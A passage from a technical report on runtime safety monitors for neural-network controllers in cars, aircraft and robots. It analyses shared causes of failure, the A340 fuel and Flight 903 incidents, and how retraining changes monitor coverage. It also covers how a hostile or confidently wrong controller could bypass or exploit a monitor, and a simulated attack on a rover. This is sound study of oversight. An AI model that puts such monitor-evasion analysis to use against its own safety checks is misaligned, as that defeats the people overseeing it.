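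The obvious remedy for a shared sensor is to add a second one that works on a different physical principle and has its own processing. To show that this works, engineers need data from situations in which the controller's sensor is wrong. They can record both sensors together, find the moments when the camera missed an obstacle, and count how often the lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) missed it too. If they record 1,000 camera failures and the lidar missed none of those obstacles, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 1,000 such cases. This bound is still 100 times the allowance for m, and it applies only to conditions like those in the recordings, which may not include the heavy spray or thick layer of snow that could blind both sensors.

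### The plant model

The monitor's recoverable set and the controller's certificate, such as the proof for the XV-15 tiltrotor, each come from a model of the plant. If engineers use the same model for both, a single wrong number in it can invalidate both.

The braking example used a model in which the car could brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the road is damp and the true figure is 5 m/s². As before, the monitor lets the neural controller accelerate at 36.4 m, and at the next check the car is 34.3 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.3 m/s. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the car needs 41.2 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h. The monitor should have taken over at 43.2 m.

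The speed at impact is 20.3 × √(1 − b/6), where b is the true braking in m/s². Because of the square root, even small errors matter:

| True braking | Error in the model's favour | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5.94 m/s² | 1% | 2.0 m/s |
| 5.7 m/s² | 5% | 4.5 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 17% | 8.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 33% | 11.7 m/s |

A certificate for the neural controller would not help. Suppose engineers proved, with the same 6 m/s², that the controller always brakes fully from 35 m and therefore never hits anything. On the damp road, it would still hit the obstacle at 7 m/s. A monitor that checks the controller's next command would not intervene, because full braking from 33.3 m is enough under the model. Both proofs are mathematically correct, but they assume stronger braking than this road allows.

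This kind of error counts toward s. If the car needs full braking on such a road once in 100,000 hours, the shared model adds 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. That is 100 times the target of 10⁻⁷ in the worked allocation, however good λ and m looked in the model.

An experiment with a one-tenth-scale racing car shows how much it matters that the model fits the real world. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues fitted a simple model of the car to driving data. Their monitor used the model to compute every position the car could reach in the next second if the learned controller's current command stayed the same. If any of those positions touched a wall or a traffic cone, a fallback controller that steers towards gaps took over.

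In 1,440 simulated runs, the car crashed 93 times. Of these crashes, 53 happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with controllers that had learned by imitation. Musau and colleagues had chosen the one-second horizon partly from how long the real car took to stop, but friction in the simulator was quite different, and the simulated car needed a longer horizon. Extending it eliminated these collisions in later runs. The problem occurred even though the fitted model closely matched its validation data on average.

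The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the track had no obstacles and the learned controllers were in charge for only about 9% to 26% of the time. Some of the simulated crashes may have come from the fallback, which nobody had verified, rather than from the model. Musau and colleagues state that their safety guarantees hold only if the model represents reality well.

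Engineers can test a model by measuring the real plant in many conditions and by checking whether the recoverable set still holds when the model's parameters change. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on an inverted pendulum that varied the parameters by 5% and sampled points on the boundary of the recoverable set. The fallback could recover from all of them, though the paper notes that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. A 5% variation would also have been too small for the car on the damp road, where the braking figure was off by 17%.

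The safest approach is to build the recoverable set from the lowest plausible braking deceleration. With 4 m/s², the monitor in the braking example would take over at 53.5 m instead of 36.4 m, and the car would be safe on most wet roads. With 1 m/s², roughly the grip of ice, the distance would be 208 m, and the neural controller would rarely be in control near anything. Engineers have to choose a value between these, and then rely on the car never meeting a worse road or on some other way of recognising one. Giving the controller and the monitor separate models helps only if the models are wrong in different ways. Two teams that get their tyre data from the same supplier may make the same error.

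### The computing platform

A neural network usually runs on Linux with large software libraries that nobody developed to safety standards. The chips it runs on are designed for high average speed, and their delays vary a lot. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the network, a crash, an overloaded memory connection or an attacker can disable both.

Separate computers would prevent most of this, but they add weight, cost and power use. Nesti and colleagues instead put everything on one chip and split it into two virtual machines with a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware. One virtual machine runs the network under Linux. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, and only it can command the motors. Each has its own processor cores and memory. The hypervisor can also divide the fast cache memory and reserve bandwidth, so that a busy network can't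 slow the monitor down.

The first test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright by swinging a horizontal arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked that the state lay inside an ellipsoid from which the fallback controller could recover, and that the network was still delivering fresh commands. When a push made the network begin to lose control of the rod, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and then returned control to the network.

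In 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network and back took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond control period. Zero late results in 10,000 is still compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 270 late commands an hour at 250 cycles a second. The monitor detects late commands and can use the fallback, so they are not missed failures. The monitor's own calculations took only a few microseconds, so the isolation protected the most important part of the system.

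The pendulum experiment has another weakness. The Simplex theorem requires the monitor to check the state at the end of the next period, but the monitor checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge skipping the prediction because computing time was limited and the recoverable set was a cautious estimate. They report that the omission never caused a problem.

The second test was a rover in a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor used lidar distances to define three zones around the rover. In the outer two, it limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person restarted it. Nesti and colleagues ran three checks:

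- They commanded nearly full speed, about 3 m/s, towards a wall. The rover slowed in stages and stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds of one lidar scan.
- They imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands through its internet connection. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

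These demonstrations give no failure rate, and three members of the team own shares in Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor. The demonstrations do show that the network can misbehave badly, or come under outside influence, without causing the monitor to fail.

But the rover also shows that a design can isolate the software and still leave the network and the monitor with a common cause of failure. The network steered by three distances, to the left, ahead and to the right, and the monitor used the same three distances, from the same lidar and processing program. If the lidar's beam passed through a glass door, the network would drive the rover at the door and the monitor would allow it. Nesti and colleagues recommend checking the sensors for faults but leave this outside their study.

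Both virtual machines also depend on one chip, one power supply and one hypervisor. On the rover, both ran versions of the same Linux release, so a bug in it could affect both. The pendulum was better because its monitor ran on a different, much smaller operating system. Tests that deliberately overload or crash the network's virtual machine can provide evidence of isolation, as can a proof of the hypervisor's code. But isolation won't keep the monitor running if the chip loses power. Under the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, an aircraft that can't survive the loss of that chip would need a second computer.

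### Requirements and health logic

A monitor with its own sensors, its own computer and flawless code can still give no warning because someone wrote a rule that switches it off. The *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how this happened on a plane that lost two engines on its way to London in 2005.

The Virgin Atlantic flight had 311 people on board. Each engine drew fuel from its own tank in the wing, and two identical fuel computers kept those tanks topped up from the other tanks. Each computer rated its own health from 0 (no known faults) to 7. The healthier one became the master, which operated the pumps and valves and sent the warnings. The other was supposed to take over if the master's health got worse.

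A fault message for one of the computers appeared shortly after take-off, and the crew tried to reset the computer but failed. Crews saw such messages on about half of their flights, so nobody was alarmed. About three hours into the flight, the master lost its connections to the pumps and valves and to the warning system. The second computer did not take over, probably because earlier faults had left it with an even worse health score.

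From then on, the engines were burning fuel that nothing replaced. Warnings should have appeared at several points over the next seven hours, and none did:

| Time (UTC) | What happened or should have happened |
|---|---|
| 19:34 | Automatic fuel transfer stops |
| 19:41 | Warning that the centre tank is not feeding the wing tanks |
| 01:28 | Warning that the tail tank is not feeding the wing tanks |
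| 02:28 | Warning that the outer tanks are not feeding the inner ones |
| 02:58 | Low-fuel warning for engine 1's tank, at 1,000 kg |
| about 03:30 | Engine 1 loses power, and engine 4 begins to do so minutes later |

All of these warnings had to come from the master. As a backup, a separate device measured the fuel level and sent its own low-fuel signal when a tank held between about 700 and 840 kg. The warning computer ignored this signal unless *both* fuel computers had failed, and it counted one of them as working because that one was still sending data.

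Two further safeguards failed for related reasons. Each fuel computer contained a checking processor that should have shut the computer down when it failed to send a low-fuel warning, but a programming mistake in the current software version had removed this ability. The crew were the last safeguard, and they looked at the fuel page six times during the flight, for 12 seconds or less each time. The display normally turned a low fuel quantity amber on the master's instruction, but without that instruction the quantity stayed green.

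The aircraft had more than 25 tonnes of fuel on board when engine 1 stopped. The captain saved engine 4 by opening the valves that connect the tanks, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. Afterwards, both fuel computers, both level-measuring devices and both warning computers passed their bench tests.

The backup could warn the crew only if the system it was backing up had failed *and been recognised as failed*. If a fuel computer had partly failed but still appeared to be working, the probability of a missed warning was 1. A fault tree drawn from the wiring would have shown the backup as a separate branch because it had its own electronics, and engineers might have multiplied its failure probability by that of the fuel computers, as if the two were independent. Littlewood and Rushby trace the common cause to a mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health,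 which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

The AAIB recommended that the backup signal should always trigger a warning, and that a computer with failed outputs should never be the master. Airbus added wiring and new software so that either source could trigger the warning. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (2006) covers modifications to the fuel control system and the warning computers on this family of aircraft. The AAIB also found that European regulations required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters but not on large airliners, and it asked EASA and the FAA to require one.

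A designer could easily build the same flaw into a neural controller by having the system ignore the monitor when the network reports high confidence, a tempting way to reduce false alarms. Wan and colleagues use this rule as an example of a harmful shortcut. A network that is confidently wrong would bypass the monitor every time, so no bound below 1 on the false-admission probability would hold for every possible network.

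To find such rules, engineers can list every condition that can silence, delay or disable the monitor, and check whether any of them depends on the controller or on the status it reports. They can then simulate partial failures, such as a controller that still sends data but no longer responds to the plant. Bench tests of single components are poor evidence here, as the A340's computers show. A second team that analyses the hazards without seeing the first team's list may find a missing requirement. But a second analysis can't rule out hazards that both teams missed, and engineers have no failure counts for those hazards.

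### Evidence and remaining doubt

For each shared cause, a safety argument needs evidence of separation and an allowance in s for whatever that evidence leaves open.

| Shared cause | Evidence that would count against it | Residual doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or learned perception | A different physical principle and separate processing; few joint errors in recordings of the controller's failures | Conditions that blind both sensors; too few recorded failures to support a very small m |
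| Readings that fit two states | A design-time proof that excludes the dangerous state, or commands that are safe in both | Sensor errors larger than the assumed distribution allows |
| Plant model | Measurements of the real plant; a recoverable set built from the worst plausible values | Conditions outside the measured range, such as ice; effects missing from every model |
| Computer | Separate hardware, or a tested hypervisor with reserved cores, memory and bandwidth | Power supply, chip and hypervisor faults; bugs in a shared operating system |
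| Requirements and health logic | No silencing condition that depends on the controller; simulated partial failures; a second hazard analysis | Hazards that nobody thought of |

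## Does the safety argument survive retraining the neural controller?

The safety argument survives retraining if the monitor's guarantee holds for any controller in any state. If the argument relies on a miss probability that engineers measured with an earlier version of the network, it fails, because retraining changes the situations in which the network fails. The same monitor may catch far fewer of the new failures.

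Developers of driving networks retrain them often, using data from cars already on the road. Runtime assurance looks ideal for this, and Seto and colleagues presented Simplex in 1998 as a way to upgrade a controller safely while the plant keeps running. Engineers would verify the monitor and fallback once, then replace the network as often as they liked. In the failure budget, they would measure the monitor's *coverage* once and estimate only a new λ for each network. Coverage here is 1 − m, the share of the controller's failures that the monitor catches in time. (ASTM uses the same word for a set of operating conditions.)

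Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, because coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor.

### A better driver in a less safe car

They tested the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network did everything from perception to control, and they saved it at five stages of its training. The monitor used conventional software and a lidar, a sensor the network didn't use. From two successive scans it estimated the position and relative speed of objects ahead, and it braked when the car came too close to an object to stop comfortably.

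The network from each stage drove the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default level, h0, had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles, and h3 doubled both. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.

Terrosi and colleagues first recorded every trip without the monitor. They then replayed the network's commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and they could not have told whether the monitor would have prevented that crash.

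The network's own driving improved between stage 2 and stage 5 at every traffic level, but the car as a whole got worse:

| Traffic level | Network's own crashes per km | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| h1 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| h2 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| h3 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

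At h2, the later network caused 26% fewer crashes by itself, but with the monitor the car crashed 18% more often. Reusing the coverage from stage 2 to predict the stage 5 car's crash rate gives an average of 0.107 crashes per km across all four levels, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

The monitor still made every version of the car safer. Training also helped over the longer run. The stage 5 car crashed less than the stage 1, 3 and 4 cars at every traffic level, though the stage 2 car did better.

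The fall in coverage is better established than the rise in crashes. Each traffic level had 600 trips with at most one crash per trip, so the number of crashes the monitor failed to prevent at h2 was at most 150 at stage 2 and at most 240 at stage 5. With counts that small, the ratio of the two crash rates has a standard error of at least 10%, so chance could explain an 18% rise at one traffic level, though it is less likely to explain a rise at all four.

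### Why coverage changes

Coverage is an average over the failures that a particular controller produces. Suppose failures of kind i occur at rate λᵢ and the monitor misses a fraction mᵢ of them. Then

m = Σλᵢmᵢ / Σλᵢ

Retraining can change m through the rates λᵢ alone, even if every mᵢ stays the same. Here is an invented example with two kinds of failure, and totals close to those at h2:

| | Old network | New network |
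|---|---|---|
| Slow approaches to a car ahead (monitor prevents 90%) | 0.50 per km | 0.20 per km |
| Sudden swerves (monitor prevents 40%) | 0.20 per km | 0.31 per km |
| All crashes without the monitor | 0.70 per km | 0.51 per km |
| Coverage | 76% | 60% |
| Crashes with the monitor | 0.17 per km | 0.21 per km |

The new network avoids most of the slow approaches, which the monitor would usually have caught. If that were the only change, coverage would fall to 65%, but the car would be safer, with 0.14 crashes per km. The car becomes less safe because the new network also swerves more often.

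Lower coverage after an update isn't necessarily a bad sign. The whole car's crash rate can rise only if failures that the monitor handles badly become more common, or if the monitor handles the same kind of failure less well, perhaps because the car now drives faster. Terrosi and colleagues did not break the crashes down by kind, so we don't know which of these happened in their car.

They credit the general point to *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010), which studied systems in which one part does the work and another checks it for errors. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain as the safety of the model with its monitor minus the safety of the same model alone. By that definition, the gain depends on the model, so engineers cannot carry it over to another one.

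Terrosi and colleagues tested an immature car that crashed about once every kilometre or two without the monitor. This gave them many crashes to count, but it makes the car a poor model of a commercial one. Their monitor also couldn't cause a crash, whereas a real one might brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. They conclude that the effect exists and that a safety argument can't assume it is rare, but they don't claim that it is common.

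The two-second limit may also have lowered the coverage figures. A car at 50 km/h, the highest speed in the study, covers 28 metres in two seconds and needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². That leaves less than a second to detect the obstacle and start braking. A monitor that could act earlier might have prevented more crashes, although its coverage could still have changed with the network.

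It is unclear whether training on the monitor's alarms makes coverage fall faster. Phan and colleagues trained their rover's network this way, penalising commands that its monitor rejected. If a monitor detects only some dangers, this training mainly removes failures the monitor would have caught. Coverage then falls towards zero, but the vehicle becomes less safe only if the failures the monitor misses become more common.

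### Later studies

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a mature driving system, but robotics researchers have tested monitors on controllers they weren't built for. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala et al., 2026) used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its monitor uses the network's internal activity to give each run a risk score. On the task it was fitted to, it scored a failing run higher than a successful one 62% of the time. This fell to 53.6% when both the task and the version of the network changed, compared with 50% for guessing.

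The switch changed both the task and the network, so the drop in monitor accuracy can't be attributed to retraining alone. Each monitor was also trained on only ten runs, and for one of the four models the monitor's accuracy didn't fall.

Jadhav and colleagues then let the monitor keep learning from the outcome of each run, which raised the average after a switch to 65.6%. In the first ten runs after a switch, the learning monitor did no better than the frozen one, but in runs 21 to 30 it ranked 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 51% for the frozen monitor. That delay may be acceptable for an arm that drops a cup, but a car's monitor would have to learn from crashes or from failures in a simulator.

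A monitor that doesn't use the network's internals may transfer better. The one in *ReAP* (2026) uses camera images and the movements the controller proposes. Trained on one robot controller and used on a quite different one, it scored 0.746 on the paper's main accuracy measure, compared with 0.780 for a monitor trained on the second controller. With the controllers swapped, it scored 0.629, compared with 0.701. The tasks were the same throughout, so this is a cleaner test of changing the controller, though only in simulation.

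A new controller can also change how the people around it behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car that avoided the region where its planner expected a pedestrian to walk. The region was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. But the pedestrian moved away from the car, so every new plan for the car also changed the pedestrian's path. When the researchers calibrated the region once and kept it, the pedestrian stayed inside it in almost none of the later runs. Leaving the region removes the basis for the guarantee, though it doesn't necessarily mean a collision. In a second simulation, with drones that had all learned to avoid each other, none of the methods compared led to a collision.

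A safety filter can go wrong for a similar reason. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which a quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but in the real plant the rate is −(1 + x)u, so the command moves x in the opposite direction.

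The old controller always sends u = −0.3. This makes x rise in the real plant, so every run is safe. Engineers measure the model's error in these runs and find that it stays below about 1.34 in 90% of them. They add this figure as a margin to a filter, which then requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. Since x is at most 1 at the start, the filter sends a command of at least 0.84, which lowers x in the real plant. Every run becomes unsafe within 1.2 seconds. The example is extreme because the model has the direction of control backwards, but the old controller's perfect safety record did not reveal this error.

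### A guarantee for every controller

Wan and colleagues prove that a different kind of monitor can give a guarantee that holds after any retraining. In each cycle, the monitor uses its own information to certify a set S of permitted commands. If the controller's command is in S, the plant carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A command is *viable* if it keeps the plant safe and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards, as in the Simplex theorem.

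**Theorem.** The highest probability with which any controller can get a nonviable command carried out equals the probability that S contains a nonviable command.

The plant carries out only commands in S, so it can carry out a nonviable command only if S contains one. The probability in the theorem is therefore an upper bound on the probability that any controller causes the plant to carry out a nonviable command. A hostile controller that knows the plant's true state and can see S reaches this bound by choosing a nonviable command whenever S contains one.

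The monitor's errors therefore have to be rare for the whole set at once. It isn't enough for them to be rare for each command separately, because a controller may try again after a rejection. Suppose a planner proposes ten dangerous paths in turn, and the monitor wrongly accepts each with a probability of 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

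If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe path and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of fifty is 92%. Without independence, the chance for ten paths can range from 5%, if the monitor is wrong about all of them together, to 50%, if it is never wrong about two at once. This doesn't require a hostile planner, since many planners routinely try another option after a rejection. An update that makes a network propose ten paths per cycle instead of one could raise m from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁴, even if each path is as good as before.

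The filter for the car approaching an obstacle avoids this problem. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, it permitted any acceleration up to 2 m/s², and a network could not get more than that by proposing different commands. A wrong distance reading could make the limit wrong, but that is a single error however many commands the network tries.

A monitor can test one command at a time, as a Simplex monitor does, instead of writing out the whole set, as long as it tests every command against the same possible states with an exact calculation. Retries become dangerous when the monitor's errors vary from one proposal to the next, for example because it uses a learned critic or a random sample of simulated outcomes.

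### The bound for a whole journey

To extend the guarantee over many decisions, Wan and colleagues have the monitor keep a set of states that the plant might be in. It permits a command only if the command is viable in all of them. Three things can go wrong:

- **Γ** is the probability that the true state is ever outside the monitor's set of possible states during the journey.
- **ε** is the probability, at a single check, that the monitor permits a command that isn't viable in every possible state. Σε is the sum over all checks.
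- **η** is the probability that the *design-time certificate* fails. This is the engineers' proof that the plant stays safe as long as it carries out only viable commands or hands over to the fallback in time.

The bound then follows in three steps:

1. If the true state is always in the monitor's set, and the monitor permits only commands that are viable throughout that set, every permitted command is viable in the true state.
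2. At every check, the plant then either carries out a viable command or hands over to the fallback in a situation that the certificate covers. If the certificate holds, the plant stays safe.
3. A safety violation therefore requires at least one of the three failures. The probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε + η

The bound has no term that describes the controller, so it holds even if someone replaces the network mid-journey with one designed to cause an accident. The classic Simplex guarantee is the special case in which the monitor knows the exact state and makes no errors, so only η remains in the bound.

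The sum of ε over all checks can be large because a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even with ε = 10⁻⁹, these would add 3.6×10⁻⁵ to the bound, 360 times the worked allocation's target for an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a calculation without random sampling, which always respects the set of possible states and makes ε zero. The remaining risk then comes from the state estimate and the certificate.

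### What the theorem assumes

The *no-bypass* assumption is that the network can reach the motors and brakes only through the monitor, and that nothing it sends can weaken the monitor's test. The monitor can safely use the network's output to shrink the set of permitted commands, but not to enlarge it. If the network can reach the actuators directly with probability p, the violation probability is at least p times the rate at which the network would output nonviable commands, and nothing limits how much retraining can change that rate. Wan and colleagues also assume a single monitor, so a design with separate monitors for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

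The certificate assumption is harder to meet, because η must cover every controller, including one that keeps triggering the fallback from the most difficult states it can reach. The budget's fallback failure probability, f, isn't enough to cover every controller. In the worked allocation, f was 3×10⁻⁶ and the fallback took over about once every 91 hours. Even with the same f, a new network that triggered the fallback once a minute would cause the hazard at a rate of 1.8×10⁻⁴ per hour, 1,800 times the target. Engineers can limit repeated takeovers by making the vehicle stop and stay stopped after a takeover.

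Γ must also hold for every controller. If engineers know a firm limit on each sensor's error, they can calculate the possible states without knowing which controller is driving. But an error estimate based on recorded journeys may fail for a network that drives faster or follows other vehicles more closely. Wan and colleagues point out that conformal methods calibrated on one controller's journeys don't by themselves give a bound for all controllers. The conformal monitor of Sinha and colleagues has this limitation because the term Δ in its bound can grow when the controller changes.

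### How both results can be true

Terrosi and colleagues measured an average over the failures of one network, while Wan and colleagues require a bound that holds in every state. A monitor can do well on average without having a useful bound. The lidar monitor prevented three-quarters of the crashes at stage 2, but there were probably situations in which it almost never helped. If a retrained network failed only in those situations, the monitor's coverage would be close to zero.

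Engineers who can't get a bound for every state may be able to get one for every kind of failure. In the invented example, the monitor missed 10% of slow approaches and 60% of swerves. Applying the 60% miss rate to both kinds would give 0.31 crashes per km for the new network, compared with the actual 0.21. That bound would remain valid after any retraining that changed only the mix of the two kinds. It would fail if the new network had a third kind of failure, or swerved so sharply that the monitor missed more than 60% of its swerves.

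A bound that holds for every state doesn't get lower when the network improves, and it requires the monitor to refuse many harmless commands where sensors can't distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. Wan and colleagues expect a poor network to reduce performance rather than safety, because more of its commands fall outside the permitted set.

### What to recheck after an update

The work after an update depends on the kind of monitor:

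| Kind of monitor | What carries over | What engineers must recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a set of commands, with error limits that hold for every controller | The whole bound Γ + Σε + η | That the new network still can't bypass the monitor or slow it down |
| Certifies a set, with sensor or model errors estimated from recorded runs | The method for calculating the set | The error limits, using runs with the new network |
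| Tests proposals separately, with an error rate that holds in every state | The error rate for one proposal | How many proposals the network makes per cycle |
| Detects danger with a measured coverage | The monitor's code and any proofs about it | m, φ and f with the new network |
| Reads the network's internal activity | Little apart from the code | The monitor itself, which probably needs refitting before engineers measure it again |

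The network can slow the monitor down if they share a computer. A larger network may use more memory bandwidth, so engineers should repeat their timing tests even when the safety bound doesn't depend on the network. They also have to redo any proof about the network itself, such as the one for the XV-15 controller.

For a monitor with measured coverage, some of the old evidence remains useful. Retraining the network doesn't change the probability that the monitor's logic has a design fault, which Littlewood and Rushby use in place of m. But it can change the chance that the monitored property looks fine while the controller is causing danger, so engineers have to estimate that chance again.

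After retraining, measuring a very small m takes as many failures as it did the first time, and all of them have to come from the new network. If that network fails a tenth as often as the old one, collecting them on the road takes ten times as long.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a way to avoid starting from nothing. Engineers recalibrate with the current controller, then add a margin for the planned change:

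new margin ≥ q + β × (largest change in the commands)

Here q is the error limit that held for the required share of runs with the current controller, and β limits how much a change in the commands can increase the error. The method works well in the paper's examples, where successive controllers differ only in one safety setting. It would be much harder to apply to a retrained network, which might behave like the old one almost everywhere but send a completely different command in one rare state. β can also grow exponentially with the length of the run, so the margin could become impractically large.

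Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the network and monitor together after every change, and their procedure is a good starting point. Engineers can run the old and new networks through the same scenarios, replay the crashes with the monitor, and sort the crashes by type. If no type of failure has become more common and the monitor still catches the same share of each, the whole system can't have become less safe. If one type has become more common, engineers know what to investigate before they release the update, even if the new network fails less often overall.

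## What do false alarms and an imperfect fallback cost?

A false alarm is a safety problem because it transfers control of a plant that was in no danger to a fallback that might fail. In the worked allocation, false alarms caused ten of every eleven takeovers and, given the fallback's failure probability f, used 30% of the failure budget.

A takeover can also do harm when the fallback works as designed. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may run into it. If the hazard includes these collisions, f must include them too. The allocation sets f at 3×10⁻⁶, so at most three unnecessary stops in a million could end in a crash of any kind, which seems unachievable for hard braking in heavy traffic.

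False alarms also tempt people to turn the monitor off. At one false alarm per 100 hours, a robotaxi that works 16 hours a day would have one about once a week. Suppose the operator responds to each by switching the monitor off for an hour. The monitor is then off about 1% of the time, so the miss probability m rises to about 10⁻². Missed failures alone then come to 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times the target. Designers can build the same weakness into the software, as they probably did on the A340 whose warning computer ignored an independent low-fuel signal.

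### The bound for false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby give a bound for false alarms to go with their bound for missed failures:

false-alarm rate ≤ M₂ + F_B2|np × P_B2

- **M₂** is the rate of false alarms caused by anything the monitor shares with the controller, such as a sensor that sends a wrong reading.
- **P_B2** is the probability that the monitor has a design fault that could make it raise a false alarm.
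- **F_B2|np** is how often per hour the monitor would raise false alarms if it had such a fault ("np" stands for "not perfect").

A monitor without such a fault never raises a false alarm by itself, so the average false-alarm rate is the probability of a fault times the rate that a fault would produce. An assessor can multiply estimates of that probability and that rate only if their beliefs about the two are independent. Littlewood and Rushby see no reason why they shouldn't be, but this is debatable because a careless development process could make faults more likely and also make them cause more false alarms.

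P_B2 is separate from P_B1, the corresponding probability for missed failures, because a monitor can be perfect in one respect and useless in the other. For example, a monitor that always raises the alarm misses no failures, but it also raises the alarm whenever nothing is wrong.

The bound for missed failures was M₁ + F_A × P_B1, where F_A is the controller's failure rate. The monitor can miss a failure only if the controller fails first, which a decent controller rarely does. With F_A and P_B1 both at 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶ per hour. A false alarm doesn't require the controller to fail, so if a faulty monitor would raise one every hour, P_B2 has to be 10⁻⁶ to give the same rate. Littlewood and Rushby use 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ as examples of what the two kinds of error might require, but 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times smaller than the most optimistic probability of imperfection they consider credible.

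Testing can relax the requirement on P_B2. Littlewood and Rushby think statistically valid tests could support a value of around 10⁻³ for F_B2|np, which would allow P_B2 to be around 10⁻³ as well. At a constant rate, about 4,600 hours without a false alarm would give 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻³ per hour. Those hours can come from ordinary operation, whereas evidence about missed failures can be gathered only when the controller fails. But a single false alarm caused by the monitor's own logic proves that the monitor is imperfect, which makes P_B2 equal to 1.

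Engineers can also make each false alarm less costly. If c₁ is the cost of a missed failure and c₂ the cost of a false alarm, the total risk is

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2|np × P_B2)

On the A340, an alarm from a better fuel monitor would probably have led the pilots to follow their standard troubleshooting procedure, so c₂ would have been small. For a monitor that takes the controls away, c₂ depends on the fallback.

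The bound leaves out a source of false alarms that matters a lot for neural controllers. A monitor that compares noisy measurements with a threshold will sometimes raise the alarm unnecessarily, even if its code is flawless. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per million checks means one every 28 hours. Staying within the allocation of one per 100 hours would require fewer than three per ten million checks. Littlewood and Rushby attribute these errors to the monitored property and exclude them from P_B2, so engineers have to measure them and add them to φ.

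### Flight 903

The blank displays on American Airlines Flight 903 came from a badly chosen property of this kind. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators to the FAA, describes the May 1997 flight from Boston to Miami. The aircraft levelled off at 16,000 feet. Both pilots believed the autothrottle was holding 210 knots, but according to the flight recorder it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and the stall warning sounded. It then rolled steeply left and right and lost more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

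During the upset, white diagonal lines replaced the main displays for two or three seconds, leaving the pilots only the standby instruments for attitude, speed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

The monitor had misclassified the real roll rate as faulty data, which triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby write that a data connection reset, but according to the NTSB's letter, which relies on information from Airbus, the computers that draw the displays did. These computers reset and test themselves for several seconds if a value such as roll, pitch or airspeed changes faster than a set limit.

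The NTSB (1997) gave the probable cause of the upset as the crew letting the speed fall until the aircraft stalled and then using poor recovery techniques. But the monitor's false alarm took away their main instruments while they were trying to recover.

Airbus told the NTSB that nobody had reported such a reset during an upset before. The monitor may have rarely raised false alarms in ordinary flight, because aircraft hardly ever roll that fast. Its false alarms came in the rare conditions where they did the most harm, so multiplying an average φ by an average f would have badly underestimated the risk. Suppose such upsets happen once in 100,000 hours, the displays go blank every time, and the blank displays turn one upset in 100 into a crash. That adds 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour. If engineers had measured the chance that a reset causes a crash only in calm flight, where it might be one in a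 million, they would have calculated 10⁻¹¹.

The NTSB recommended changing the software so that a reset could not happen during an upset, and warning crews in the meantime. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the information available to that subsystem, and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there. They suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant data connection, or checksums, which are extra numbers sent with the data so that corruption can be detected.

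### Stopping safely or carrying on

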